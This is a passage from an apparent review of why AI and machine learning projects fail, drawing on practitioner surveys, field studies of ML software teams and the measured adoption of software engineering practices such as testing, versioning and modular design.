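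These answers probably under-represent problems that appear late in a project. When the researchers asked about each phase of the life cycle, they received 249 answers on understanding the problem, 138 on deployment and 112 on monitoring. Practitioners whose projects stopped early never had to connect a model to an old billing system, so they cannot name that as a cause. Training-serving skew and drift mostly harm systems already in use, and a system that slowly gets worse after release would rarely meet the survey's definition of failure.

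Ermakova, Blume and colleagues, in *Beyond the Hype*, asked 112 people to rate a fixed list of causes of project failure. They drew up the list from 18 earlier studies and interviews with 13 experts, then ran the survey in autumn 2019. They asked about "data-driven projects", a broader group than AI-based systems, and counted a project as unsuccessful if it added no real business value or nobody put the result into operation.

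Poor understanding of the business and poor data quality ranked highest, with 63 percent of respondents rating the effect of each on their unsuccessful projects as critical or significant. Slightly more chose "critical" for business understanding. The next highest were understanding what users need (57 percent), access to data (54 percent), and budget and time (52 percent). The sample leaned heavily towards media and telecommunications, where 77 percent of respondents had worked on projects.

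The same survey suggests that people inside a company disagree about which projects failed. While 34 percent of respondents said that managers or customers regarded more than three quarters of their projects as successful, only 21 percent believed so many had added real business value.

### Too much process or too little

Practitioners also blame the way companies organise the work, but in contradictory ways. According to ITPro, many of RAND's interviewees found agile development a poor fit for AI. In agile development, teams work in short, fixed periods called sprints and adjust the plan after each one. The early exploration of data has an "unpredictable duration", so a team may have nothing to show when the sprint ends. RAND blames rigid versions of the method and recommends letting teams adapt it.

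Other sources cite too little structure. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* names the lack of a defined project management method as one of the main reasons for the projects' low success rate. Of Ermakova and colleagues' respondents, 42 percent rated the role of unstructured execution as critical or significant. Among Kalinowski and colleagues' respondents, 54 percent used Scrum, an agile framework, and a third used no framework.

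Both complaints can be right. A two-week sprint is much better suited to connecting a finished model to the billing software, because programmers can estimate how long that takes, than to finding out whether old invoices contain any useful signal. None of these studies compared the results of teams that worked in different ways, so they cannot show which complaint matters more.

### What managers reported in 2026

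The infrastructure managers Gartner surveyed in late 2025 also mostly blamed expectations and data. Many of those who had seen an AI initiative fail said they had expected too much, too fast, assuming that AI would immediately automate complex tasks, cut costs or fix long-standing problems. Gartner doesn't report what percentage gave this answer. The survey's 57 percent figure is the share of managers who had seen at least one failure, not the share who blamed their expectations.

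Gartner does give percentages for two other causes. Among managers who had faced setbacks, 38 percent said that persistent skill gaps were still a problem. The figure for managers who said that poor or missing data had directly caused a project to fail is also 38 percent. If this is a share of all the managers surveyed, two thirds of the 57 percent who had a failure blamed data. If it is a share of only those who had a failure, a minority of them did.

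Some projects may look like failures because nobody decided how to measure success. In The National CIO Review's *Gartner: Enterprises Move Beyond AI Hype Toward Practical AI Projects*, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock says that 40 percent of chief information officers cannot identify the value they get from AI, and that most companies have no performance measure that matches the improvements AI brings.

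Larger budgets do not seem to be removing the organisational causes. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* cites a Cisco index based on 7,985 senior leaders. While AI budgets grew, the share of companies whose boards were receptive to AI fell from 82 to 66 percent, and cultural readiness in one group of companies fell from 40 to 31 percent. Companies may be getting worse at preparing for AI, or leaders may judge themselves more harshly after trying it.

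### How data problems pass unnoticed

All these studies list data among the main causes, but data problems are easy to miss when they occur. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google described how this happens in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), after interviewing 53 people who built AI for high-stakes fields, such as health care, in India, Africa and the United States. They used the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing harm later, and 92 percent of the interviewees had experienced at least one.

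To see how a cascade works, suppose the company using the invoice model buys a smaller firm and imports 2,000 of its invoices, which have no payment dates. The billing software requires a date, so a clerk enters each invoice's due date. All 2,000 now seem to have been paid on time, although 30 percent were paid late. The data scientist adds them to 8,000 of the company's own invoices and finds no missing values. The model learns that the smaller firm's customers always pay on time.

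The test sample comes from the same records, so the error raises the score. The model appears to be right on all the imported invoices and is right on 80 percent of the others, or 84 percent overall. In live use it is right for only 70 percent of the smaller firm's customers, which lowers the overall figure to 78 percent. When late payments rise some months later, the manager may blame the model and the data scientist may suspect drift, but neither has a reason to think of the clerk.

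gunnhildsp (2021), in *Data excellence as a first-class citizen of AI*, a blogger's notes on the subject, attributes cascades to a field that undervalues data work in its metrics, its prestige and its teaching. More recent accounts describe similar causes. At a workshop covered in Real World Data Science's *Why We Should All Be Data Quality Detectives* (2025), participants blamed time pressure, confusion over who was responsible, and the habit of assuming that someone else had already checked the data.

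A pilot can also hide data problems. Bain observes that pilots often succeed because somebody has cleaned their data by hand, and that the faults return when the company tries to extend the system. This is a consultant's observation, and Bain gives no figure for how often it happens. It implies that some failures at the scaling stage began with data that nobody had repaired at the source, though managers might report them as problems of cost or integration.

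### Purpose, data, organisation and technology

The table groups the causes from the four main studies. In the first three rows, the percentages from Ermakova and colleagues are the shares of respondents who rated a cause as critical or significant. In the last row, they are the shares who agreed that a cause played a part, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Group | RAND, engineers | Kalinowski and colleagues, practitioners | Ermakova and colleagues, practitioners | Gartner, infrastructure managers |
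|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Leaders misunderstand or badly explain the problem | Problem understanding, then expectations | Business understanding (63%), user needs (57%) | Expected too much, too fast ("many") |
| Data | Unsuitable or insufficient data | Data quality | Data quality (63%), data access (54%) | Poor or missing data (38%) |
| Organisation | Impatience, shifting priorities, too little spent on infrastructure | Outside the top three | Budget and time (52%), cultural resistance (44%) | Skill gaps (38%) |
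| Technology | Newest tools used for their own sake, tasks beyond current AI | Outside the top three | Technology unavailable or not advanced enough (26%), wrong tools (21%) | AI expected to handle unpredictable IT operations |

All four studies rank purpose and data high among the causes. Ermakova and colleagues ran their survey three years before ChatGPT appeared and Gartner ran its survey three years after, so this agreement is unlikely to come from one generation of technology. It also extends beyond engineers, since the Gartner managers admitted to unrealistic expectations of their own. They had less reason to invent this cause because it reflects badly on them.

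Kalinowski and colleagues' result deserves extra weight because respondents came up with the answers themselves. Ermakova and colleagues took their list partly from earlier literature, so their survey could confirm familiar causes but was unlikely to reveal new ones.

The studies' findings differ more on the other two rows, organisation and technology, partly because the boundary between them is unclear. A company that lacks the servers to run its model has both a technical problem and a budget problem. The table lists infrastructure under organisation because of the budget problem, but moving it to technology would make technology look considerably more important.

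### Is the technology rarely to blame?

Many commentators conclude from such studies that the technology is almost never the cause. In an article published by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, the author argues that projects fail for human reasons and not because of "the algorithms or the data". The author goes through RAND's five causes and attributes each to a human factor. For example, the article blames failures from immature technology on technical staff who did not teach their leaders what AI cannot do. The author presents this as a personal reading of RAND's report. By this reasoning, no failure could count as technical, because somebody could always have foreseen it.

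*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* cites better evidence for the claim, which Hoque, Davenport and Nelson reported in MIT Sloan Management Review. Among data leaders at large companies, 91 percent named culture and change management as the main obstacle to becoming data-driven, and only 9 percent named technology. But becoming data-driven means changing how a whole company makes decisions, which is a different problem from getting one AI system into production. A company could become data-driven and still choose a task that no model can do, or fail to become data-driven and still run a good fraud detector.

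The Gartner survey gives a reason to doubt that leadership alone explains why AI projects fail, because failures clustered in certain kinds of work. Managers most often saw AI fail when they used it to repair IT systems automatically or to let agents manage workflows. More than half said their successes came in IT service management, such as helpdesk work, where suppliers offer mature products. If leadership were the whole explanation, managers who had both successes and failures should have done about equally well in both kinds of work. They may have prepared worse for the ambitious projects, but a simpler explanation is that current AI is better at IT service management than at automatic repair or managing workflows.

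People can blame the same failure on expectations that were too high or on an AI that did too little. Suppose the company with the invoice model sends reminders to everyone the model flags, and 60 percent of those customers would have paid late without a reminder. The clerks receive complaints from the other 40 percent and stop using the system. They blame the model, the data scientist points out that nobody had said how many needless reminders were acceptable, and the manager thinks the clerks resisted change. A survey would record a technical cause, an unclear goal or cultural resistance, depending on who answered.

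Stating the goal at the start might not have saved the project. If the company had asked for 90 percent, the team might have found within weeks that no model could reach it with the available data. An unclear goal is the cause of a failed project only if a clear one would have led to a different model, a different use for the same model, or a different project.

Technical problems may also come to light later than organisational ones, because a firm that has never agreed on a goal does not get far enough to find out that its model is too slow. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, firms with more AI experience reported more trouble with technical fit and regulation than newcomers did.

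AI projects also fail because teams choose the wrong technique, a cause that the usual categories hide. *AI Application Operations* (2026), which draws on its authors' own deployments, lists using "the wrong kind of AI" for a problem among the common reasons for failure. It attributes this to an unexamined assumption that machine learning methods are interchangeable, and to a tendency to treat a good demonstration as proof that a system can be deployed. These are errors of technical judgement that a manager could not have prevented alone, and a better algorithm would not have helped unless someone chose it.

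The surveys support the narrower claim that practitioners rarely name a faulty algorithm or a missing tool as the main reason for failure. Even so, a quarter of Ermakova and colleagues' respondents agreed that the technology they needed was unavailable or not advanced enough, so such problems are not rare. They should become less common as models improve, but a project with no agreed purpose will fail whatever model it uses.

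### Comparing failures with successes

A problem found in failed projects did not necessarily cause the failures, because successful projects may have had it too. Suppose that 55 of 100 projects fail, which is about the rate among Kalinowski and colleagues' respondents, and that 33 of the failures (60 percent) had unclear goals. Unclear goals are associated with failure only if fewer than 60 percent of the other 45 projects had them.

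| Successful projects with unclear goals | Failure rate with unclear goals | Failure rate with clear goals |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 45 (60%) | 33 of 60 = 55% | 22 of 40 = 55% |
| 9 of 45 (20%) | 33 of 42 = 79% | 22 of 58 = 38% |

Clearer goals make no difference in the first row, but in the second they are associated with a failure rate half as high. RAND, Kalinowski and colleagues, and Ermakova and colleagues asked only about failures, and a survey that does so would give the same answer in both cases.

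A commercial survey by S&P Global found that organisations with above-average failure rates were more likely to report problems with communication and targeting than with the technology, according to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*. This supports the idea that organisation matters, but the same people supplied both the failure rate and the explanation. In the infrastructure survey, Gartner reports a strong correlation between success and support from leaders, with 26 percent of successful managers having full executive support. Most successful managers evidently lacked it, and the press release gives no matching figure for managers without a success.

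Gartner (2026) made a more direct comparison in a separate survey of 353 data and AI leaders. Organisations that reported successful AI initiatives spent up to four times as large a share of their revenue on foundations such as data quality, governance, staff skills and change management as organisations with poor outcomes did. The fourfold figure is the largest difference, not the typical one. Success could also lead to higher spending, since a company whose early projects earn money can more easily approve a bigger data budget. Following the same companies over time and recording what they spent before each project began would help to separate the two explanations.

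Researchers can also avoid relying on memory by watching projects as they happen. Stanford HAI reports that Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Karunakaran traces the disappointing results to the earliest dealings between developers and other employees. This explanation agrees with what practitioners say about purpose, but it comes from only one company.

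## Field studies of software teams that take on machine learning

Since about 2018, software engineering researchers have interviewed and surveyed teams that add learned models to their products. They mostly ask how this work differs from building other software, who does which part, and where it goes wrong. Most of them spoke to people at several companies, usually once, whereas the Stanford group followed one fashion company for four years.

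*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) is a good source on how teams organise themselves, but it cannot show how many projects fail. Nahar and Lewis recruited only people whose systems were in production or due to go there, so projects that companies had already dropped are missing. The introduction quotes two failure rates, 87 percent from VentureBeat and 53 percent from Gartner. The Gartner figure is misquoted, because Gartner had said that 53 percent of projects do get from prototype to production.

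### Data, reuse and modules at Microsoft

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, most of them in senior roles, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists, of whom 551 (about 13 percent) answered. Based on the replies and their own judgement, the researchers identified three ways machine learning differs from the kinds of software Microsoft had built before.

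Teams that take on machine learning have to find, manage and keep track of data. Programmers have good tools for recording every version of their code, but not of their data, whose columns may change several times a day. A team of twenty can't rely on memory to know which records date from before a change, as a single engineer can.

Reusing a model takes different skills from reusing code. A programmer who wants a library to behave slightly differently can edit its code, but nobody can usefully edit a model's weights by hand. A company that wants its invoice model to predict late rent as well has to collect rent records and find someone who knows how to retrain the model.

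Finally, models are hard to keep as separate modules. Companies usually give each module to one team, which needs to know only what the neighbouring modules accept and return. Entanglement breaks this arrangement because one model's results affect how another should be trained. Two teams may therefore have to work closely together even if their code is entirely separate.

The point about reuse is the most outdated, because a programmer without training in machine learning can now often adapt a general-purpose model by rewriting its instructions.

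Amershi and colleagues also sorted 308 respondents into three equal groups by AI experience and ranked the problems each group mentioned, with 1 as the most frequent.

| Problem | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
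| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data problems ranked first in every group, so experience does not seem to make them go away. Deployment rose from fifteenth place among the least experienced to fourth among the most experienced. Amershi and colleagues suggest this is because experienced engineers get the harder tasks. Beginners may also not have brought a model that far yet, which would fit the few answers about late phases in Kalinowski and colleagues' survey. Either way, a company whose first AI team consists mostly of beginners is likely to underestimate the work that comes after building the model.

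These findings come from employees of one company, Microsoft, describing their own work, and few other firms could match its in-house systems for training and releasing models. Other firms may struggle mainly with problems Microsoft had already solved, such as finding engineers to run a model.

### How far the work differs from ordinary development

Microsoft's questionnaire went only to people interested in AI, so it cannot show whether other programmers would have made the same complaints. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, by Wan, Xia and colleagues, included a comparison group. The researchers interviewed 14 people at three companies in Hangzhou, China, who had built both machine learning systems and other software, and compiled 80 statements about the differences. Three focus groups cut the list to 31. Then 342 people in 26 countries, three quarters of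 them in China, rated how well each statement described their own work; 98 worked on machine learning and 244 on other software.

The ratings confirmed 11 of the 31 differences. The machine learning group ran more preliminary experiments while deciding on requirements, and found it harder to plan tasks accurately. They more often said collecting test data was laborious, and were less likely to believe that good test results guarantee good performance in production.

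Most of these differences are small. Wan and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which pairs every machine learning respondent with every respondent who doesn't do machine learning, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the second agrees more strongly with a statement from the share in which the first does. For the statement that good test results guarantee performance in production, the delta was −0.23. If a fifth of the pairs gave equal answers, the machine learning developer agreed more strongly in about 29 percent of pairs and the other developer in about 51 percent. Many of the other developers distrust their tests too. Only the need for mathematics and statistics showed what Wan and colleagues class as a medium difference, at 0.45.

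The survey found no clear difference for 18 statements, including the interviewees' claims that machine learning projects have more uncertain requirements, that their test results are harder to reproduce, and that their bugs tend to be in the data instead of the code. People who build other software described their own work in much the same way, though these are familiar claims about machine learning. With 98 people, the survey may have been too small to reveal a difference.

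The survey results contradicted the interviewees on two statements, one of which was that machine learning teams use automated testing tools less than other teams do. The likely reason is that 39 of the 98 machine learning respondents built frameworks and libraries, not applications. Wan and colleagues had emailed contributors to popular open-source projects such as TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models, and much of a toolkit is ordinary code. Framework builders reported far more automated testing than application builders did (a delta of 0.48), so the interviewees may have been right about teams that put models into products. Application builders were also much more likely to say that the available data limited what their software could do.

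The invitation told people that the researchers wanted to know how machine learning changes development, so participants may have exaggerated the changes. Most of the differences were still small, which strengthens the impression that much ordinary practice carries over.

Testing looks like the main exception. *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, a 2019 poster on reliable machine learning systems by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes a web questionnaire that a Japanese research group on machine learning engineering circulated in June and July 2018. It received 278 valid answers, about a third from people in research and development and a quarter from people in software development. For each kind of work, from gathering training data to running the finished system, respondents chose between several answers. These ranged from saying that existing methods and tools would do, to saying that the old thinking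 still held but the tools were immature, to saying that the old thinking hardly applied any more.

Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019) report in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証*, an article on testing machine learning systems, that 40 percent of respondents chose the most drastic answer for testing and quality assurance. Besides the missing test oracle, they describe a problem with agreements between developers and clients. Ordinarily, developers and clients agree on a specification, and the work is done when the software meets it. With a learned model, nobody can promise a level of accuracy beforehand, and it is hard to judge what level would satisfy the users.

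Only 40 percent chose that answer, and even that is probably an overestimate, because the group circulated the form partly among its own members, who had joined a community devoted to the idea that machine learning needs its own engineering.

In the same questionnaire, respondents chose which qualities had been important in past projects and which would be in future ones. Being able to explain an output came first for both, at 71 and 65 percent. Long-term maintenance rose the most, from 27 to 44 percent. Many respondents evidently expected to spend more time maintaining models than before.

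### Agreeing on what to build

Differences in technique matter less if people can divide the work sensibly. Nahar and Lewis studied how people divide it by interviewing 45 people from 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. About half worked mainly on machine learning, and 9 were mainly software engineers. The researchers mapped each organisation's teams, marked where interviewees reported trouble, and sent the participants a draft. Ten replied, and all broadly agreed with it.

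Thirteen organisations built the model first and a product around it afterwards. Their data scientists were often given some data and told to predict something accurately, with little idea of who would use the prediction. One team's customers were fairly happy with the results but disliked how the system looked and worked. Another 13 organisations started from a product and added a model to it. Their product teams sometimes made promises before asking whether they were achievable with a model. This could also happen where the model came first. At one such organisation, the project manager wanted to claim that the system had no false positives, which the data scientist knew was impossible.

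The remaining two organisations developed both in parallel and reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. Two organisations are too few to recommend this arrangement on that evidence alone, but it fits the request of data scientists at the other organisations to be present when promises were made.

Whatever the order, written requirements rarely covered more than accuracy and data security. Some interviewees said neglecting speed or the ability to handle many users had caused problems when they connected the model to the product. Only two people on model teams had ever received a requirement about fairness.

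Nineteen of the 45 interviewees said that it was hard to estimate how long a model would take. The true number may be higher, because interviewers did not ask everyone the same questions. When time ran out, three interviewees' teams released models they considered substandard, which any survey of production rates would count as successes. At one organisation, managers postponed or cancelled the release, and this case is the closest evidence in these interviews on why projects stop before production.

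### Handing over the data

Nahar and Lewis heard about disagreements over training data more often than any other problem. In most of the organisations, the people who built the model did not collect or own the data, and often could not speak directly to anyone who understood it.

One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and was expected to build a model from it. More often, the product team handed over a single batch of records and thought that was enough, although the model would need new data for as long as it ran. Eight interviewees had built models that did well on the data they were given but badly on live data. They could not check for this beforehand because nobody could tell them what the live data looked like. In the DoorDash case, by contrast, engineers could compare the logs of both systems and find the cause.

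Teams could have trouble getting data even from within their own company. One team asked the group that ran its company's data warehouse (a central store of business records) for data, but the group declined to assign people to help because the project's effect on profit was hard to measure. Without the data, the team couldn't show that the project was worth anything.

Model teams that hired their own people to collect or label data were noticeably more satisfied. Their problems came from vague instructions and unspoken assumptions. One interviewee gave several labelling companies the same specification and got widely different labels back. If the company with the invoice model asked two firms to mark "disputed" invoices, one might mark every invoice a customer had phoned to ask about, and the other only those a customer had refused to pay.

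In February 2019, Ishikawa and colleagues interviewed four Japanese companies, two that built machine learning systems and two that commissioned them. In ordinary software projects, developers leave design documents and test records in an agreed form for whoever maintains the system next. The researchers found that the companies had no adequate guidelines on what to keep for machine learning systems, or in what format.

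### Handing over the model

Data scientists typically learn statistics and train models on a data set that somebody gives them. Software engineers learn to build and run systems with limited money and information. Getting a model into a product takes both sets of skills, and the organisations in Nahar and Lewis's sample divided the work in four different ways.

| Who deploys the model | Organisations | Trouble that interviewees reported |
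|---|---|---|
| Software engineers, using code or model files from the data scientists | 4 | Engineers rewrite the code, or know too little about the model to integrate it |
| The model team, which offers predictions to the other teams' software | 18 | Data scientists take on engineering that they dislike or struggle with |
| One small team that does everything | 5 | Members still split into separate groups or lack engineering support |
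| A separate deployment team | 1 | None singled out |

The first arrangement lets each side do the work it knows, but software engineers then have to maintain code that data scientists wrote to find out whether something works. In two of the four organisations that used this arrangement, engineers said they had to rewrite the code they received. They also complained about missing documentation and about data scientists who kept no record of which data had produced which model.

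Having the model team deploy its own models avoids the hand-over but assumes that the team has engineers. Several data scientists said they struggled to convince their managers to hire one. Even a team with engineers may have too few. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) examines whether an older systems engineering method suits these projects. It quotes a practitioner whose company had one software engineer for every four machine learning scientists, which left the engineers little time to help.

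Small misunderstandings also cause problems. Data scientists use "performance" to mean a model's accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean how fast the model responds. At one organisation, the product and model teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project, after much back and forth.

Interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Those at the largest technology companies expected every data scientist to have engineering skills. Others preferred to hire software engineers who knew a little data science and could turn experimental code into something that runs reliably. Nahar and Lewis found no arrangement that was clearly best. The better-organised teams in their study wrote down who was responsible for what, documented the interfaces between teams and hired engineers specifically for deployment. Interviews can't establish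 whether those habits caused the better results.

### Looking after a model in production

After release, often no one took responsibility. Data scientists at several organisations said that their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system with the model in it. Some companies gave this testing to an existing quality assurance department that had never tested a learned model. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the system behaved in use, and the practice was best established at the largest technology companies.

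Ishikawa and Tokumoto describe similar uncertainty about who should hold the test data. Some engineers would rather use all the data for training. Others want an independent colleague to keep a separate test set and use it only once, to decide whether to accept the model, because a team that can repeat the test will eventually tune its model to pass. When the article appeared, both views were personal convictions with little evidence behind them.

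Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who worked on applications such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. They concluded that success in production depends on velocity, validation and versioning. Velocity is how quickly engineers can try out an idea. Validation means catching bad changes early, preferably before they reach users. Versioning means keeping earlier models and data sets so that engineers can compare them or go back to them.

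Versioning is most clearly useful when something breaks. The engineers often replaced a faulty model with an older or simpler one, and they could return to an older model only if someone had kept it. Programmers also roll back faulty releases, but machine learning engineers may need the old data too, because an older model can fail for the same reason as the new one if its inputs have changed. Velocity and validation conflict because testing takes time. A team that tests each change on live users for two weeks, one after another, can try about 26 changes a year, and most experiments do not improve the model.

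*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper on 18 such interviews, reports that the main themes had stopped changing by the sixteenth. The researchers therefore probably captured what this kind of engineer thinks, but the engineers may not be typical. Shankar and colleagues sought out people who already ran models for a living, while Nahar and Lewis mostly found organisations where nobody had that job, which is probably why their accounts of production differ so much.

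### Which problems recur

In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers based on interviews or surveys of more than 4,758 practitioners in total, and sorted over 500 mentions of challenges into groups. They did the review because they thought new studies were mostly finding the same problems again.

Data problems are the most common kind in the broader review by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, which also covers papers that propose methods. The field studies had similar results. Data problems ranked first at every level of experience at Microsoft, and data caused the most disputes in the 28 organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied. In the study by Wan and colleagues, machine learning respondents rated data processing as more important to success than other developers did.

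This agreement is less independent than it looks, because researchers read each other's work. Nahar and Lewis drew up their interview questions after identifying the collaboration problems in 15 earlier papers, which made it easier to find those problems again. The number of mentions is also a poor measure of how much harm a problem does. An unmonitored model that loses money for years may come up in far fewer interviews than messy spreadsheets that each waste a week.

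Martínez-Fernández and colleagues' review includes many studies of testing and quality but few of maintenance. More than two thirds of the papers had appeared since 2018, so many of the systems they describe were too young to need much maintenance. The Japanese respondents expected maintenance to become more important, which suggests that practitioners had noticed the gap.

Newer field evidence on the move from prototype to production is thin. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, held between December 2024 and March 2025 and lasting 60 to 90 minutes each, about the engineering changes involved in turning a prototype into a product. The notebooks of the title are files in which data scientists mix code, results and notes. Some of Nahar and Lewis's model teams handed notebooks to software engineers several years earlier, so this kind of hand-over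 has continued since general-purpose models arrived. Thirteen interviews are too few to show whether it has become less common. The older studies can't show this either, because the researchers did not go back to the same companies.

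## Software engineering practices and their measured effects

Several of the problems in these field studies, such as vague requirements and unmaintained models, also occur in ordinary software. Programmers have spent decades developing practices to prevent them. Six of the best established are written requirements, testing, version control, continuous integration and release, modular design, and agile planning. Each relies on an assumption about how software behaves that is less true of learned components, so teams have had to adapt them.

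Serban, van der Blom and colleagues collected 29 recommended practices from academic papers, blogs and white papers for *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020). They asked 313 practitioners how fully their teams followed each one, then ranked the practices from 1 (most widely followed) to 29.

### Requirements

Requirements engineering, the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do, relies on people being able to describe the right behaviour in advance. With a learned component, they can describe the goal but can't know how accurate the model can be until they try to build it.

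A business goal may not determine what the model should predict. A phone company that wants to lose fewer customers could predict which customers will leave, estimate when each will leave, or sort customers into groups that behave alike. Each task needs different data and a different measure of success. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 published methods for getting from a business problem to a machine learning solution. Only four gave partial guidance on choosing the task or algorithm, and none gave systematic guidance. One of the four, a tool called SmartML, can pick the best algorithm for sorting cases into categories but can't assess whether sorting them is the right task.

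A requirement adapted to an AI-based system starts from the decision that the prediction will support and states the consequences of each kind of error. Grote and Bogner (2023) learned this while building a system that chooses shares and trades them automatically, which they describe in *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices*. They first wanted a model that could predict, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether a share would rise by 1.6 percent the next day. Their early models were ineffective, and a stockbroker told them that even the best traders profit on only 55 to 60 percent of their investments.

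If a share p of trades succeeds with an average gain g, and the rest fail with an average loss l, the average profit per trade is p × g − (1 − p) × l. A system that succeeds on 60 percent of its trades makes money as long as its average loss is less than 1.5 times its average gain. One of Grote and Bogner's models was right 83 percent of the time and would still have lost money, which means its average loss was more than about 4.9 times its average gain. They replaced the original target with a precision (the share of "buy" predictions that turn out right) of at least 60 percent, and worked on reducing losses and increasing gains.

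Techniques for finding out what people want from a system seem to carry over well to AI. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies, 40 of which used established methods for this step, most often interviews. Methods for writing the requirements down are harder to carry over. Only three studies used an existing one, while 30 introduced new ones.

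### Testing

Ordinary software tests still work for most of an AI-based system. If some code counts a customer's payments in the last 30 days, a programmer can give it three invented payments, two of them recent, and check that it returns 2. The model itself has no test oracle, meaning a way to determine the correct output for any given input, so teams measure its error rate on past cases it was not trained on, both overall and for groups of cases, called slices, such as new customers. They also test the data, for example by checking that no column has suddenly gone blank.

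A bug in the code around a model can make the model look better than it is. In the trading system, two duplicated lines of code gave profitable shares different input values from unprofitable ones. The model's 99.5 percent accuracy made the researchers suspicious enough to test the code. They concluded that testing it more often would have saved them several days.

Testing a model on the cases it trained on overstates its precision. One of Grote and Bogner's models had a precision of over 99 percent on its training cases and 65 percent on unseen ones. The size of the error depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour model makes each prediction from the k most similar past cases. If the case under test is still among those past cases, it is its own closest match and supplies one of the k votes. This mistake raised the measured precision by more than 12 percentage points with k = 5, but by only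 0.29 with k = 100.

Test scores vary between runs even when the test is correct. Grote and Bogner found that precision could vary by up to 5 points depending on which cases were in the test set, so they recommend averaging several runs. If the pass mark is 60 percent, a single score of 61 is weak evidence that the model meets it.

Serban and colleagues' respondents were slow to adopt two testing practices. Testing the code that prepares a model's inputs ranked 23rd in adoption, and automatically rerunning old tests after each change ranked 27th.

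### Version control

Programmers record every change to their code so that they can return to any earlier version. Code history alone is not enough to recover a model, because training with last month's code on this month's data produces a different model. Teams can adapt the practice by giving the data, settings, training code and resulting model their own version numbers and recording which ones belong together. This practice ranked third in Serban and colleagues' survey.

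If a customer complains about a needless reminder, the company can investigate that prediction only if it has kept the inputs and the version number of the model that produced it. This practice ranked only 19th. Storage can be an obstacle. Grote and Bogner calculated that logging every prediction would take about 12 gigabytes a year, while logging only those that led to a purchase would take less than 120 megabytes. But the shorter log would leave out the shares the system wrongly ignored, so they could not learn from those mistakes.

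### Continuous integration and release

In continuous integration, a server rebuilds the program and reruns its tests whenever a programmer changes the code. Many teams also release the new version automatically if all the tests pass. This works if the program changes only when its code does, and if a version that passes the tests is at least as good as the one before. Neither is certain with a learned component, because live data can change while the code stays the same, and a retrained model usually does better on some cases and worse on others.

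Teams therefore also run the process when the data change, on a schedule, or when monitoring shows the model is getting worse. Before release, a gate compares the new model with the current one, both overall and on each slice of the data. The new model may then run in shadow mode, and the team keeps the old one available for rollback. In Serban and colleagues' survey, automatic rollback ranked 13th, continuous integration 16th and shadow mode 25th.

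A release gate that checks a model on many slices of data will often block a good model by chance. If a team checks 20 independent slices, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The team has to limit the gate to a few slices that matter or allow a small drop in performance on each.

How often to retrain is also unsettled. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes a method that retrains a model only when needed to keep its forecasts from getting worse, because the engineers who would otherwise make that decision are scarce and expensive. It demonstrates the method on a delivery platform in London. It also notes that practitioners take many of their monitoring practices from software vendors, and that their value is unknown because nobody has formally compared the alternatives.

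### Modular design

Modular design is meant to let programmers change one part of a program without touching the others. Entanglement makes this harder, so teams put the model behind a fixed interface, often as a separate service that other programs call. In Kalinowski and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of respondents deployed models as separate services, 43 percent built them into the application that used them, and 24 percent used a rented platform. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

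Running the invoice model as a separate service lets the company replace it without rebuilding its billing software, but a change in what the predictions mean can still affect that software. If the software sends a reminder whenever the predicted chance of late payment is above 70 percent, a new model that tends to give higher probabilities will cause more reminders, even if the interface stays the same. The team can reduce this risk by checking the number of reminders, as well as the model's accuracy, before release.

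Dividing their system into modules made it easier for Grote and Bogner to replace a data supplier than to change how they predicted share prices. When their supplier of share prices cut its limit from 200 requests a minute to 10, they switched to another by changing one component. But they had built the whole system before its model, and each time they found a better way to predict prices, they had to change much of the rest. For example, predictions from daily prices can run before the market opens, but predictions from minute-by-minute prices must finish within seconds. They called building in this order a "huge mistake" and concluded that more interfaces around the model would have helped.

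The practices most specific to modular models are also the least used. Removing input variables that no model needs ranked 28th in Serban and colleagues' survey, and giving each input an owner and a documented reason ranked last. These practices would have prevented the failure in Sculley and colleagues' example of the forgotten product numbers.

### Agile planning

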